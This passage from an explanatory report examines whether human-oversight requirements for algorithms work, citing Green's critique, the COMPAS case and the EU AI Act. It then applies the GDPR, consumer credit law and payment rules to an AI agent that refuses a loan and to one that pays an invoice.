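1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and judge when to override it.
2. Research shows that people mostly can't do this reliably.
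3. The policies therefore don't prevent the harms they are supposed to prevent.
4. Because they appear to, they make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

A 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court illustrates the fourth step. Eric Loomis had challenged a judge's use of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, partly because its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using the scores even though they couldn't examine how the program worked, partly because judges still had discretion over the sentence. It required that judges receive written warnings about the program's limits and not let the scores determine the sentence.

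Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. If the oversight failed its test, that would be a reason not to use the system, whereas at present an agency might just tell its staff to be more careful.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that Article 14 is meant to be one safeguard among several. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks and meet requirements for accuracy and security, and human oversight is particularly for the risks that remain. The text of the law supports this reply, but the reply is weaker if regulators find it easier to check that an overseer exists than to check the other safeguards.

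Another reply is that human review lets people explain their circumstances, as well as catching errors. Someone refused a loan may have started a new job last week, which no record shows yet. A reviewer who is poor at spotting the agent's mistakes in a pile of files may still be able to listen to one applicant. This supports a right to human review on request more than it supports routine sign-off by a clerk.

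The second step of Green's argument also doesn't apply to some kinds of oversight. Reviewers in the experiments described earlier usually had only the machine's output and whatever they could work out from it. A clerk who must phone the supplier gets independent evidence, and so doesn't need to reason better than the agent. The fourth step is the hardest to prove, because it requires knowing whether agencies would have rejected these systems if they couldn't point to human oversight.

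Some of Green's critics and supporters could agree on testing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of checks, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a bank has a stop button and a trained overseer, while an experiment could plant errors to see whether the overseer notices them. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch, so its effect will depend largely on which kind of test regulators accept.

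### An agent that refuses a loan

Suppose someone in Germany applies to a bank for a €15,000 car loan. The bank's AI agent reads the application and bank statements, calculates a score and emails a refusal.

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. The bank needs one of the three exceptions, most likely that the decision is necessary for the contract, and must provide a human review if the applicant asks for one. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that the bank can't count on avoiding Article 22 by having a clerk glance at the score and confirm the refusal. The EU's new consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also give the applicant a right to human intervention and an explanation whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision.

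From 2 December 2027, the agent will also be high-risk under the AI Act, unless it was already on the market and its design hasn't changed significantly. The reasons given in the Act's recitals, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are that credit scores affect access to housing, electricity and telephone services, and can perpetuate discrimination. The provider will have to design the agent so that people can oversee it. The bank will have to assign a competent person with the authority to do so, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses such a system.

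Small changes to an agent's task can change how the law treats it. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists systems that only help applicants fill in the form, or only value the collateral, as outside the high-risk category. A system that assesses companies for credit without evaluating individuals' personal finances is also outside it. A British lender could let the same agent refuse the car loan without relying on any of the three EU exceptions, as long as the lender used no sensitive data and provided the safeguards.

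Using an agent for this job could be unlawful if its behaviour changes after release. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The bank would therefore have to record which version of the model refused each applicant and test every new version before using it.

### An agent that pays an invoice

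The $4,180 payment to the paper supplier raises few of these issues. It doesn't involve assessing anyone's creditworthiness, so Article 14 doesn't apply, and paying a company isn't a decision about an individual under Article 22. That could change if the supplier were a sole trader and the agent refused to pay. Data protection law still covers names and other personal details on the invoice, and an agent that emails the supplier's staff in the EU must make clear that it's an AI.

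If the agent pays a fraudster, the company usually bears the loss under US states' rules for business transfers if its bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure, such as checking the company's credentials, which the company had given to the agent. The company will probably still owe the real supplier $4,180. It can try to recover the money from the fraudster or, if its contract allows, from the agent's vendor.

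Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it doesn't. Businesses can opt out when they submit payments in batches. A company that lets an agent pay invoices should not opt out, and should hold any payment that triggers a warning until a person has reviewed it. If the agent goes ahead despite a warning, the company could bear the loss.

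Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the UK's existing payment rules leave questions about consent and liability unresolved when an agent starts a payment for a customer, and that the Financial Conduct Authority might change the rules. In November the regulator asked firms to consider whether they should accept such payments at all. A bank could therefore refuse the invoice agent's instructions even though the company has authorised the agent to pay.
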